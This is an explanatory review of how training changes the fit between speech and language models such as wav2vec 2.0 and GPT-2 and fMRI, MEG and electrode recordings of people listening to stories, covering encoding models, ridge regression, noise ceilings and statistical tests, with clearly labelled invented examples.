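# How training changes the match between speech and language models and human cortical responses to speech

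## The models, the brain recordings and the question

Speech models and language models are artificial neural networks, programs made up of layers of simple units that turn a sound recording or a text into long lists of numbers. Over the past decade, neuroscientists have begun to compare these numbers with recordings of the human brain. They play a story to a person, run the same story through a network, and test how well the network's numbers predict the activity of the person's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Predictions from networks trained on large amounts of speech or text are well above chance. More surprisingly, predictions from untrained networks are too, although they are usually worse. The difference in accuracy between trained and untrained networks is the part of the match that training accounts for.

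Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) made this comparison on a large scale in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*. They gathered brain scans of 412 people who had listened to audiobooks and stories in their native language (351 in English, 33 in Mandarin and 28 in French). They ran the same audio through two copies of wav2vec 2.0, a speech network released by Facebook AI in 2020. One copy had been trained on 600 hours of recorded speech, roughly what an infant might hear while acquiring a language. The other copy, the untrained network, had the same layers and connections, but its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, were still at their random starting values.

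For each copy, the researchers fitted an encoding model, a regularised linear regression that predicts the brain signal from the network's activations, and tested it on held-out data. The brain score, R, is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals. The training gain, ΔR, is the trained network's brain score minus the untrained network's. Both copies have the same architecture and receive the same audio, so any difference between their scores comes from the weights. How large is the training gain, where in the cortex does it appear, and what does a network learn in training that makes it match the brain more closely?

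### How the networks work

The input to wav2vec 2.0 is the raw waveform, with 16,000 measurements for each second of sound and no transcript. The network that Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe in *wav2vec 2.0* has two main parts. The first is a series of seven convolutional blocks. A convolution slides a short filter along the signal and applies the same weights at every position. Each block also shortens the sequence, so the seventh outputs one frame for every 320 measurements, or 20 milliseconds. Each frame is computed from 25 milliseconds of sound.

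These frames pass to the second part of the network, a stack of 12 transformer layers in the smaller version and 24 in the larger. Each layer recomputes every frame as a weighted mixture of all the frames in the input, with weights that depend on the frames' content. This operation, called self-attention, lets a frame in the middle of a word carry information about the whole word and the words around it. A frame can also draw on later sound, which a listener would not yet have heard.

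Training consists of hiding part of the input. About 49% of the frames give way to a single filler vector, in stretches that last 299 milliseconds on average. Meanwhile a separate module translates each original frame into a unit from a limited stock. It picks one entry from each of two lists of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations. At every hidden frame, the output of the transformer (c) should resemble the unit that belongs there (q) more closely than it resembles 100 decoys, which come from other hidden frames of the same recording. The training loss for that frame is

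−log [ exp(sim(c, q) / 0.1) / Σ exp(sim(c, q̃) / 0.1) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and the sum runs over the true unit and the 100 decoys. The loss is small when c points in nearly the same direction as q and away from the decoys. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps. A second term in the loss pushes the network to use all its units. Because the decoys come from the same recording, the speaker's voice helps little in identifying the true unit, and the surrounding speech sounds help more. The method needs no human labels, so it counts as self-supervised learning.

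Text language models start from written text instead of sound. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a list of numbers for each. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) studied a version of GPT-2 that has 12 layers of 768 units and takes in up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Self-attention works as it does in wav2vec 2.0, except that each token's representation can use information only from that token and the ones before it. The network then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually did. This training is also self-supervised, because the correct next token comes from the text itself.

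Llama 3.1 is a much larger network that works on the same principle. *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The largest corpus that Hosseini and colleagues used for GPT-2 had about 9 billion.

A text model cannot process audio, so researchers give it the audiobook's transcript and use the time at which the narrator speaks each word to align the model's output with the brain recording. Text models therefore have an advantage even before training, because they receive the story already divided into words, while speech models receive only a waveform. Millet and colleagues give this advantage as one reason why text models are implausible as models of the brain.

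A layer's activations are the values its units take when the network processes a stretch of sound or text. In the smaller wav2vec 2.0, each transformer layer produces 768 numbers per frame at about 49 frames a second, so a minute of speech yields about 2.3 million numbers per layer. The network's weights change only during training, so they stay fixed while it processes a story, whereas the activations change with every frame or token.

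Before training, each weight is a number drawn at random. The initialisation consists of the rule for drawing the numbers and the random seed that determines the result. For one of their untrained networks, Hosseini and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Such a network is useless at predicting words, but it already has all of its structure. An untrained wav2vec 2.0 still divides sound into frames of 20 milliseconds and mixes them in 12 successive layers, and different sounds produce different activations.

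### The path of speech through the cortex

Sound first reaches the cortex at Heschl's gyrus, a ridge on the upper surface of the temporal lobe. The primary auditory cortex, located there, represents the sound's acoustic properties (Vaidya, Jain and Huth, 2022, *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*). Processing then spreads to the superior temporal gyrus (STG), which runs along the side of the temporal lobe, and to the superior temporal sulcus (STS), the groove beneath it. These areas respond to phonetic features, such as whether a consonant is voiced or nasal.

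Three regions further along play a larger part in processing words and sentences. The anterior temporal lobe is the front end of the temporal lobe. The inferior parietal lobule is above and behind it and includes the angular gyrus, which Vaidya and colleagues assign to the brain's semantic system. The inferior frontal gyrus (IFG) is in the frontal lobe. The left IFG contains Broca's area, which may combine words into larger units.

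Evanson and colleagues traced parts of this path in people with electrodes in the brain. They predicted the recordings first from phonetic features alone, then added properties of words, such as their frequency and part of speech. Phonetic features predicted the recordings best in the STG. The improvement from adding word properties was spread more evenly, with a particular benefit in the anterior temporal lobe. The two sets of features together did not reliably predict recordings from the occipital cortex, which is at the back of the head and outside the language areas.

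The levels also differed in timing. When the researchers decoded speech features from brain activity, phonetic information peaked around 150 milliseconds after the start of a speech sound and soon vanished. Word information peaked around 350 milliseconds after the start of a word and lasted for up to two seconds. The path is only roughly ordered, since the researchers detected phonetic features in many regions besides the STG.

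### What the recordings measure

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by several seconds. It covers the whole brain at a resolution of millimetres but takes only one sample every one or two seconds (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*). The unit of measurement is the voxel, a small block of tissue. Hosseini and colleagues estimate that one voxel reflects the average activity of a few hundred thousand neurons.

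In the two seconds between one fMRI image and the next, a narrator speaks about six words and wav2vec 2.0 produces about 98 frames. Brain scores from fMRI are therefore much more informative about where a network matches the cortex than about when.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to measure, from one millisecond to the next, the magnetic fields that electric currents in neurons produce. Researchers must infer from outside the skull where the currents flow, so spatial resolution is limited to the order of a centimetre. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* reports recordings, made with a 306-channel machine, of 58 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in French and 46 who read it from a screen, one word every 300 milliseconds.

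Electrodes on the surface of the cortex (electrocorticography) or inside it (stereotactic EEG) record voltage within millimetres of its source, hundreds of times a second or more. Doctors implant them only in patients, usually to find where epileptic seizures start, and the doctors decide where the electrodes go. Researchers must therefore pool data from many patients to cover the cortex, and even then the results may not hold for healthy brains. Evanson and colleagues pooled data from 7,427 electrodes in 46 people aged 2 to 46. They sampled the voltage at least 256 times a second and kept fluctuations of up to 20 cycles a second. Each participant heard 40 minutes of *The Little Prince* on average.

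### The datasets that recur

Researchers rarely collect new scans for each comparison. Much of the evidence comes from four public fMRI datasets, which differ in ways that affect the conclusions they can support.

| Dataset | People | Material | Listened or read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narratives | 345 | 27 stories, about 4.6 hours in all; each person heard only some of them | Listened |
| *The Little Prince* | 112 (49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers) | One audiobook of 94 to 99 minutes, depending on the language | Listened |
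| Moth Radio Hour | 8 | 27 stories, about 6 hours per person; three people heard some 10 hours more | Listened |
| Pereira 2018 | About 10; counts differ between papers | 627 sentences in short passages, in two experiments of 384 and 243 | Read |

Narratives, Nastase and colleagues' collection, has many listeners but an average of just under half an hour of data from each. The Moth Radio Hour dataset, recorded while people listened to autobiographical stories told without a script, has only eight listeners but much more data from each. LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) released it in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* to provide enough data per person to fit detailed encoding models to each listener separately. Results from eight people can be very precise for those eight but may not show how much people vary.

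*The Little Prince* is useful because speakers of three languages heard the same story. Li, Bhattasali and colleagues (2022), in *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus*, quizzed their listeners to check that they were following it. The English speakers answered 89.5% of the questions correctly and the Chinese speakers 86.4%. The MEG and electrode studies used the same book in French, so it is the closest thing the field has to a common stimulus across recording methods.

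The Pereira 2018 sentences differ from the rest of the data because participants read them silently. They come from experiments that Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) report in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, which used short encyclopaedia-style passages and narratives. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, and each participant saw it three times. Hosseini and colleagues averaged the three responses to each sentence.

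The original analysis of the sentences covered eight people in one experiment and six in the other. Hosseini and colleagues list nine in each, and Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, count ten in all. Much of the evidence on GPT-2 comes from these few readers. The main language areas of the frontal and temporal lobes respond to both written and spoken sentences, so the results are relevant to how the brain processes language, but they cannot show how the cortex gets from sound to words.

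### The finding to explain

Millet and colleagues found that in the superior temporal gyrus (STG) and superior temporal sulcus (STS), an untrained wav2vec 2.0 reached 67% of the brain score of a copy trained on the listeners' own language. Training still raised the score, and the gain was far too consistent across the 412 listeners to be due to chance. Evanson and colleagues, who recorded with electrodes, found the same pattern for both wav2vec 2.0 and Llama 3.1. The untrained networks already predicted responses in the speech areas, and training raised the scores in every age group, most of all in the STG and STS.

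For brain responses to reading, the measured effect of training depends on how the untrained model is initialised. Hosseini and colleagues tested two untrained copies of GPT-2 on the Pereira 2018 sentences. The copy with the standard starting weights scored well above chance, though below the trained network, while the copy with weights from the simpler normal distribution scored around zero. Training therefore accounts for part of GPT-2's brain score if the first copy is the baseline, and practically all of it if the second is.

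A score above chance can also reflect something other than language. Hadidi and colleagues found that, in three datasets including Pereira 2018, simple variables fully explained the scores of untrained language models. These variables were mainly the position of a sentence or word and the rate at which words arrive. The result does not cover speech models, whose untrained versions take the sound itself as input.

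## Fitting the encoding model and computing the training gain

Each step in computing a brain score, from extracting the activations to correlating the predictions with the recording, involves choices that can change the score as much as training does. The training gain therefore isolates the effect of training only if researchers make the same choices for the trained and untrained networks.

### Extracting the activations

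Researchers save the activations of each layer separately, since layers differ in how well they predict brain responses. They also choose how much of the story the network receives at a time. Millet and colleagues used windows of 10 seconds of sound, each starting 5 seconds after the last. Vaidya and colleagues used windows of 64 seconds, moved them forward 10 milliseconds at a time, and kept only the activations at the end of each window. Although wav2vec 2.0 can use later sound, activations from the end of a window depend only on what the listener has already heard.

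The same choice arises with text. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, analysed fMRI and MEG recordings of 102 Dutch speakers who read isolated sentences, one word at a time. For each word, they gave the network that word, the words before it and the three previous sentences. Computing a new window for every word is slow, so some researchers take shortcuts. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025), a software library for building encoding models, includes two. One moves the window forward in steps of half its length, and the other empties the window whenever it is full. With either shortcut, how much context a word gets depends on its position in the window.

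The trained and untrained networks must receive the same windows. If one had 64 seconds of context and the other had 10, the extra context alone could make their scores differ.

The number of dimensions matters too, because a regression with more inputs has more ways to fit the data. Trained and untrained copies of one architecture have the same number of units, though compressing the activations can change the number of inputs. Evanson and colleagues reduced each layer of both networks to 50 principal components, the directions along which its activations varied most. But 50 components may retain most of the variation in one network and less of it in the other. The researchers computed the components over all the material, including the parts on which they later tested the regression. This step uses no brain data, so it gives the regression no information about the test responses, and it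 treats both networks alike.

### Matching the time scale of the recording

A network produces many activations between one fMRI image and the next, so researchers have to combine them into one value per unit for each image. Binhuraib and colleagues compared four ways of doing this, using GPT-2 and three datasets of people listening to stories. Averaging, summing and smoothing with a filter gave similar scores. Keeping only the activations for the last token before each image gave consistently lower scores, presumably because it discards the other words heard in that interval.

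The blood response is a delayed and smoothed version of neural activity. To delay and smooth each unit's activations in the same way, Millet and colleagues convolved them with a standard haemodynamic response function, the curve that blood oxygen typically follows after a brief burst of neural activity. The curve has the same shape for every voxel.

The usual alternative is to give the regression several delayed copies of the activations. If h(t) stands for the activations at image t, the input for that image becomes

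H(t) = [ h(t), h(t−1), …, h(t−k) ]

where k is the number of delays. Antonello, Turek and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations*, used copies delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The regression gives each copy its own weights, so each voxel can have its own response curve. The cost is a larger regression. A layer of 768 units with four delays needs 3,072 weights for every voxel. When Binhuraib and colleagues varied the number of delays, scores rose until the copies reached back about 9 to 12 seconds in two of their datasets, and somewhat less far in the third. Going further back brought little improvement or lowered the scores.

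Electrodes record electrical activity directly, so the delays can be much shorter. Evanson and colleagues reduced their recordings to 20 samples a second and used 24 lags, which covered the brain's response from 0.2 seconds before each moment of speech to 1 second after. With 50 components per layer, this gives 1,200 weights for each electrode.

### Ridge regression

The regression has to estimate all these weights from a limited recording. Participants in the Narratives dataset heard 26 minutes of stories on average, or 1,040 images at one every 1.5 seconds. If researchers hold out a fifth of them for testing, 832 remain for estimating 768 weights, and delayed copies would add more weights. Ordinary regression would fit the noise in those images almost as well as the signal and would predict new images poorly.

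Ridge regression avoids this by penalising large weights. For one voxel, let y(t) be the signal in image t, x(t) the network's activations after time alignment, and w the weights. The fitted weights are those that minimise

Σ ( y(t) − w · x(t) )² + λ ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error, summed over the training images. The second is the penalty, the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a number λ. If X is the matrix of training activations, with one row per image, and I is the identity matrix, the solution is

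w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

When λ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the regression relies less on details that may be noise.

Researchers choose λ by trying a range of values on the training data. Millet and colleagues tried 20 values between 10 and 100 million. They repeatedly set aside part of the training data, fitted the regression to the rest, and kept the value that gave the best predictions for the part set aside. They did this separately for each voxel, as did Toneva and Wehbe in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (2019). The best value varies across the brain. In an fMRI example in *Fractional ridge regression* (2020), voxels with more accurate models needed less regularisation.

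A fair comparison uses the same search for both networks but selects λ separately for each. If the untrained network predicts a voxel less well, it probably needs a larger penalty there. Using the trained network's λ instead would lower the untrained network's score and inflate ΔR. The search range also has to be wide enough for both networks, because if the best value found for one lies at the edge of the range, a better one may lie beyond it.

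The scale of the activations matters for a similar reason. A unit with small activations needs a large weight to have any influence, and the penalty discourages large weights. An untrained network's random weights can produce activations on a different scale from a trained network's. Caucheteux and King therefore rescaled every unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while Millet and colleagues rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1.

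### The brain score and ΔR

The regression now predicts data that were not used to fit it. Some researchers hold out one story. Vaidya and colleagues, for example, fitted their models to 26 stories and tested them on a 27th, which lasted 10 minutes. Others use cross-validation. They divide the recording into, say, five parts, called folds, fit the regression to four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested it on every fold. Each fold should be a continuous stretch of the recording, because splitting neighbouring images between training and test data inflates the scores. The folds should also be the same for both networks, because some passages are easier to predict.

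In symbols, with corr standing for the Pearson correlation, the brain score is

R = corr( y_test , X_test w )

With cross-validation, researchers average R over the folds. A perfect prediction would score 1 and an uninformative one about 0, though noise can push a score slightly below zero. The correlation depends only on how the two signals rise and fall together. A prediction that is too small everywhere, as ridge predictions tend to be, loses nothing. The training gain is then

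ΔR = R(trained) − R(untrained)

Researchers compute the training gain for each voxel or electrode in each participant and average afterwards. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou and colleagues (2022) mapped this gain across the brain for three types of language model, subtracting the scores of an untrained network of the same type and depth from those of the trained network.

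ΔR is a net figure, so it does not show whether each network predicts some part of the signal that the other misses. Caucheteux and King considered this problem when they compared levels of representation, such as word identity and sentence context. They used plain subtraction, and the results agreed with those of methods that first remove what the levels have in common.

Settings vary a good deal from study to study:

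| | Millet and colleagues | Vaidya and colleagues | Caucheteux and King | Evanson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | fMRI, listening | fMRI, listening | fMRI, reading (also MEG) | Electrodes, listening |
| Time alignment | Standard response curve | 4 delays | 5 delays, 2 to 10 s | 24 lags, −0.2 to 1 s |
| Range of λ | 10 to 10⁸ | Not comparable; chosen per voxel | 10⁻³ to 10⁸ | 10⁻² to 10⁷ |
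| Test data | 5 folds | 1 separate story | 5 folds of whole sentence blocks | 10 continuous folds per chapter |

The difference between a brain score of 0.05 in one study and 0.10 in another may therefore reflect the analysis or recording quality more than the networks. ΔR is safer to interpret because both of its scores come from the same analysis of the same recordings, but its size still depends on the settings.

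### Choosing a layer

A network with 12 layers has 12 brain scores, but researchers usually want a single score for the whole network. The choice of layer can affect that score as much as training does. In Caucheteux and King's fMRI data, the middle layers of trained language models scored 0.031 higher than the input layer and 0.011 higher than the output layer. Vaidya and colleagues found the best scores in the upper-middle layers of speech models. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) follows the common practice of fitting a separate encoding model to every layer and comparing networks by their best layer's score.

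The highest of several noisy scores is, on average, too high. In a hypothetical example, if all 12 layers of a trained network have a true score of 0.050 and their measured scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.005, the highest will be about 0.058 on average. If training has no effect, the untrained network's layers also have a true score of 0.050. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with a fixed layer of the untrained one would then give a ΔR of about 0.008 on average, entirely because of the selection. In real data the bias would usually be smaller, because the layers predict the same noisy recording and their errors tend to be positively correlated.

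Taking the best layer of both networks does not fully solve the problem. Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) measured the bias directly in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*. They compared language models, without regression, with fMRI data from people thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. For each model, choosing the best layer on four fifths of the participants and scoring it on the remaining fifth lowered the scores by a median of 0.13, or 33%.

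The loss differed greatly between models. The score of a large model with a clear peak at one depth fell only from 0.565 to 0.557. The score of a small model without a reliable peak fell from 0.278 to 0.011, so nearly all of its apparent match had come from choosing the layer that scored highest by chance. These were all trained models, but the result suggests a risk for ΔR. If an untrained network has a flatter profile across layers than a trained one, choosing the best layer for each will inflate the untrained network's score more, and ΔR will be too small.

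Layer profiles can be flat in trained networks as well. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports little difference between the layers of a multilingual language model in English, Chinese and French. In such a network, chance may largely determine which layer scores best.

The simplest remedy is to fix the layers in advance. Evanson and colleagues used the layers at 10% and 80% of each network's depth, in both the trained and untrained versions. The gain then applies only to those depths, and another layer of the untrained network might have done better. Alternatively, researchers can choose the best layer of each network on one set of listeners or passages and compute the scores on another. This removes the bias for both networks without requiring them to use the same depth.

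Researchers also favour the trained network if they keep only the voxels it predicts well. In one analysis, Millet and colleagues instead selected the 10% of voxels with the highest noise ceiling, a measure that does not depend on either network.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of the brain's response to speech would not reach a score of 1, because part of every recording is noise. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score it would reach. If S is the variance of the part of the signal that the story reliably causes, and N is the variance of the rest, the ceiling is

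√( S / (S + N) )

A voxel whose noise variance is 24 times its signal variance thus has a ceiling of √(1/25), or 0.20. Averaging n recordings of the same response divides the noise variance N by n and raises the ceiling. Researchers often divide the brain score by the ceiling to measure how close a network comes to the best possible score.

Nobody can observe S and N separately, so researchers estimate the ceiling from how well responses to the same material agree. If one person hears a passage several times, researchers can split the repeats into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages to get r. Each average is noisier than the full average because it uses only half the repeats, so they apply the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r / (1 + r). They then take the square root, because r is a correlation between two noisy averages, whereas a perfect model's prediction would contain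 no noise. Another method is to estimate the noise from how much the repeats differ at each moment, then subtract the noise's contribution from the variance of the repeats' average.

Few people in the listening datasets heard the same story more than once, so researchers often estimate the ceiling from other listeners' responses instead. For each of 290 participants in the Narratives dataset, Millet and colleagues averaged the brain responses of the others who had heard the same story, then used ridge regression to predict that participant's responses from the average. The ceiling averaged 0.117 across the cortex and was 0.287 in Heschl's gyrus, where the trained wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.214, or 74% of the ceiling.

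Such ceilings can be too low. Caucheteux and King estimated theirs in a similar way, by predicting each reader's responses from those of other readers. In fMRI, the best-scoring type of representation reached 0.048, below the ceiling of 0.060. In MEG, it scored 0.041, about twice the ceiling of 0.020. A true ceiling cannot be exceeded, so the MEG estimate must have missed much of the predictable signal.

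Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, explain how this can happen. They derived formulas for the common estimators and checked them on simulated recordings, where the true ceiling is known. They then looked for the same patterns in real data: fMRI from one person who was shown repeated images, EEG (voltages recorded from the scalp) from another person who was shown repeated images, and fMRI from 16 people who watched an episode of the television series *Sherlock*.

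The main distinction is whether the repeats come from the same person. If a person's responses to the repeats differ only by noise and the recording is long enough, the method based on the variance between repeats is accurate. The split-half method is also accurate if, in addition, the noise is equally strong in every repeat. In short recordings of voxels with weak signals, both methods can overestimate the ceiling.

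If the "repeats" are different people, every commonly used estimator tends to underestimate the ceiling. Brains differ in anatomy and organisation, so a voxel in one person may respond reliably to the story but differently from the same location in everyone else. An estimator that correlates each person with the average of the others treats that individual response as noise. Adding people does not remove this error. With a very large group, the estimate approaches the true ceiling multiplied by the similarity between the person's response and the group's, and that similarity is below 1 whenever the two differ.

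Predicting a person's voxel from many voxels in other people can give a better estimate of the ceiling, because the regression can find the combination that matches. But each added person adds voxels while the recording stays the same length, so the regression begins to overfit. In the simulations, this estimate levelled off far below the true ceiling. Some researchers fit a curve to the estimates from groups of increasing size and extend it to an infinite group. Maier and colleagues show that the usual curve also underestimates the ceiling, and they suggest that this may be why models so often exceed ceilings estimated this way.

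They did not test MEG or language data, so their explanation of Caucheteux and King's result is plausible but unproven. When an estimated ceiling is only a lower bound, they recommend reporting an interval from the raw score, which would be correct if the true ceiling were 1, to the score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. By this rule, the trained wav2vec 2.0 reached between 21% and 74% of the ceiling in Heschl's gyrus.

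Uncertainty about the ceiling affects the training gain less than it affects claims about how complete a model is. The untrained and trained scores in a voxel have the same ceiling, so dividing by the wrong value changes the size of ΔR but not its sign or the ratio between the two scores. Averages over many voxels can still shift, because voxels with low ceilings count for more after the division, and this affects comparisons of gains between regions.

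### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They describe one voxel in one listener, with five folds and the same settings for both networks.

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, trained | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| R, untrained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

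The training gain is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. A squared correlation is the share of variance that a linear prediction can account for, so the trained network's score of 0.06 corresponds to 0.06² = 0.0036, or 0.36% of the variance in the voxel's signal. The untrained network's score of 0.04 corresponds to 0.16%.

Suppose the voxel's noise ceiling is 0.20, so that even a perfect model could account for only 4% of the variance. The trained network reaches 0.06 / 0.20 = 30% of the ceiling and the untrained network reaches 20%, so the gain is 10 percentage points. In terms of variance, the trained network accounts for 0.36 of the 4 percentage points available, or 9%. Both 30% and 9% correctly describe the same result, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

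If the true ceiling is 0.25, the normalised scores become 24% and 16% and the gain falls to 8 points, but the untrained network still reaches two thirds of the trained network's score. According to Maier and colleagues, researchers often leave out the square root in the split-half method. Here, that mistake would give a ceiling of 0.04 instead of 0.20, and the trained network would appear to reach 150% of the ceiling.

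### Testing a gain across participants

In the example, the trained network does better in all five folds, but this is weak evidence of a general effect because the folds come from one person and any two of the five regressions share three quarters of their training data. The images within a fold are not independent either, because the slow blood response makes each image resemble the one before it. A test that treated them as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

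Most researchers therefore treat the participant as the unit of analysis. Each participant contributes one ΔR per voxel or region, and researchers test whether these values are consistently above zero. Millet and colleagues, Caucheteux and King, and Evanson and colleagues all used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the values by size, ignoring their signs, then compares the ranks of the positive values with those of the negative ones. If training made no difference, positive and negative values of each size would be equally likely. Because each participant counts once, the similarity between successive images does not distort the p-value. With thousands of voxels, some would pass the test by chance, so researchers also apply a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant voxels.

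This approach needs enough people. Vaidya and colleagues had six participants, each with hours of data. With six people, the two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value below 0.03, even if all six show a gain, and such a result would rarely remain significant after correction across the cortex. Studies of this kind can instead test each person separately. Evanson and colleagues did this in addition to their group tests, comparing each score with the scores from 1,000 random shuffles of the brain recording in time. Such a test shows whether a network predicts that person's brain activity, but not how common the effect is in the population.

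In large samples, by contrast, even very small gains can be highly significant. In Millet and colleagues' 412 listeners, a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on sounds other than speech scored 0.006 higher than an untrained one on average across voxels (p = 10⁻³¹). The difference between models trained on the listener's own language and on a foreign one was 0.002 (p = 10⁻¹⁵).

The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average gain is 0.002 and that individual gains vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.005. With 412 listeners, the standard error of the average is 0.005 / √412, or about 0.00025, so the gain is eight standard errors above zero. With eight listeners, the standard error is about 0.0018, and the same gain would be indistinguishable from chance. If the individual gains follow a bell curve, about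 a third of people would have a gain below zero in either case. The tiny p-value in the larger sample means the average gain is almost certainly not zero, but it doesn't show that the gain is large or present in every listener.

The test also treats the two networks as fixed. A study usually uses the same untrained network for all listeners, with weights from a single random draw. If that draw produced an unusually poor predictor, every listener's ΔR would be too high and the p-value would be too small. Adding listeners cannot correct this error, but repeating the comparison with other random draws can reveal it.

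## Choosing the untrained network, and why it predicts anything

The size and meaning of a training gain depend on what kind of untrained network researchers use as the baseline. They have to choose this before they can repeat the comparison with new random draws to guard against an unlucky one.

### Kinds of baseline

The most common baseline is a network with fresh random weights, drawn by the same rule that set the trained network's starting weights. Subtracting its score from the trained network's score leaves the effect of everything that training changed, including both what the network learned about speech or text and cruder changes, such as a wider spread of weights.

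Shuffling the trained weights controls for those cruder changes. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) did this in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, a comparison of audio networks with fMRI responses to sounds. They randomly reordered the trained values within each block of parameters, such as a single weight matrix. Each block therefore keeps the same average, spread and extreme values but loses the arrangement that training produced.

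Researchers can also train the same architecture on other material, as Millet and colleagues did with non-speech sounds. Subtracting that network's score from the speech-trained network's score leaves the contribution of speech in particular. Koumura and colleagues (2019), in *Cascaded Tuning to Amplitude Modulation for Natural Sound Recognition*, compared a sound-recognition network with regions of the auditory system. As controls, they trained one network on sounds with shuffled category labels and another on sounds whose waveforms had each been scrambled into noise with the same distribution of amplitudes. The network with shuffled labels went through as many training steps as the original, so the amount of training could not explain a difference between them.

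| Baseline | Shared with the trained network | What remains after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | Architecture | Everything that training changed |
| Shuffled trained weights | Architecture and the distribution of weights in each block | The arrangement of the weights |
| Training on other material | Architecture and training method | The contribution of the particular material |

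Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speech-trained network scores 0.060, a fresh random one 0.040, a shuffled one 0.045 and one trained on other sounds 0.050. The gain is then 0.020 over the random network, 0.015 over the shuffled one and 0.010 over the one trained on other sounds. ΔR, as defined earlier, uses fresh random weights as the baseline, so it would be 0.020.

### What random weights preserve

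An untrained network transforms its input arbitrarily but consistently. The same input always produces the same activations, and similar inputs tend to produce similar ones. For a single layer, let x and x′ be two inputs and W a matrix with d rows of independent random weights, each with mean 0 and variance σ². Averaged over random draws,

(Wx) · (Wx′) = d σ² (x · x′)

On average, a random layer W preserves the dot product of two inputs, a measure of their similarity, up to a constant factor. With hundreds of units, a single draw of W usually comes close to this average. Ridge regression depends on the activations only through their dot products. It predicts the response at a new moment as a weighted sum of the responses in the training data, with weights that depend on how similar the new moment is to each training moment. A regression on Wx therefore makes nearly the same predictions as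 a regression on x. The nonlinear steps in a real network distort these similarities but don't erase them.

In a speech model, the input x is the sound. The first layer of wav2vec 2.0 slides 512 filters along the waveform, and even with random weights their outputs grow when the sound gets louder. The network rescales each clip to a standard overall level, but changes in loudness within the clip remain.

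The filters also differ in which frequencies they pass. Consider two very short filters, one with the weights (1, 1) and the other with (1, −1). At 16,000 measurements per second, the first multiplies a 200-hertz tone, roughly the pitch of a voice, by 2.00, and a 6,000-hertz tone, typical of the hiss in an "s", by 0.77. The second multiplies the low tone by 0.08 and the high tone by 1.85. When a narrator moves from a vowel to an "s", the second filter's output therefore grows relative to the first's. Randomly drawn filters separate low and high frequencies less cleanly, but each still passes some frequencies better than others. Together, their outputs give the regression a rough description of the sound's loudness and spectrum, and the auditory cortex responds to both.

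### A word that occurs twice

An untrained text model starts from a random vector for each token, so the vectors for "sheep" and "lamb" are unrelated. But every occurrence of "sheep" starts from the same vector, so the regression can learn how a voxel responds to "sheep" in the training data and use this to predict the voxel's response when the word appears in the test data.

In an invented example, the training data contain two words, and a voxel's response relative to its average is 0.8 to "sheep" and −0.4 to "rose". The two words' vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, as random vectors with hundreds of units very nearly are. With λ = 1, ridge regression halves both responses, predicting 0.4 for "sheep" and −0.2 for "rose". The test data contain both words and a new one, "lamb". In the untrained network, the vector for "lamb" is at right angles to the other two, so the prediction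 is 0. In the trained network, "lamb" has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with "sheep" and 0 with "rose", so the prediction is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

| Test word | True response | Prediction, untrained | Prediction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| sheep | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| rose | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| lamb | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Brain score (R) | | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The training gain is 0.23, and all of it comes from the new word. If the test data had contained only new words, the untrained network would have predicted 0 for each one.

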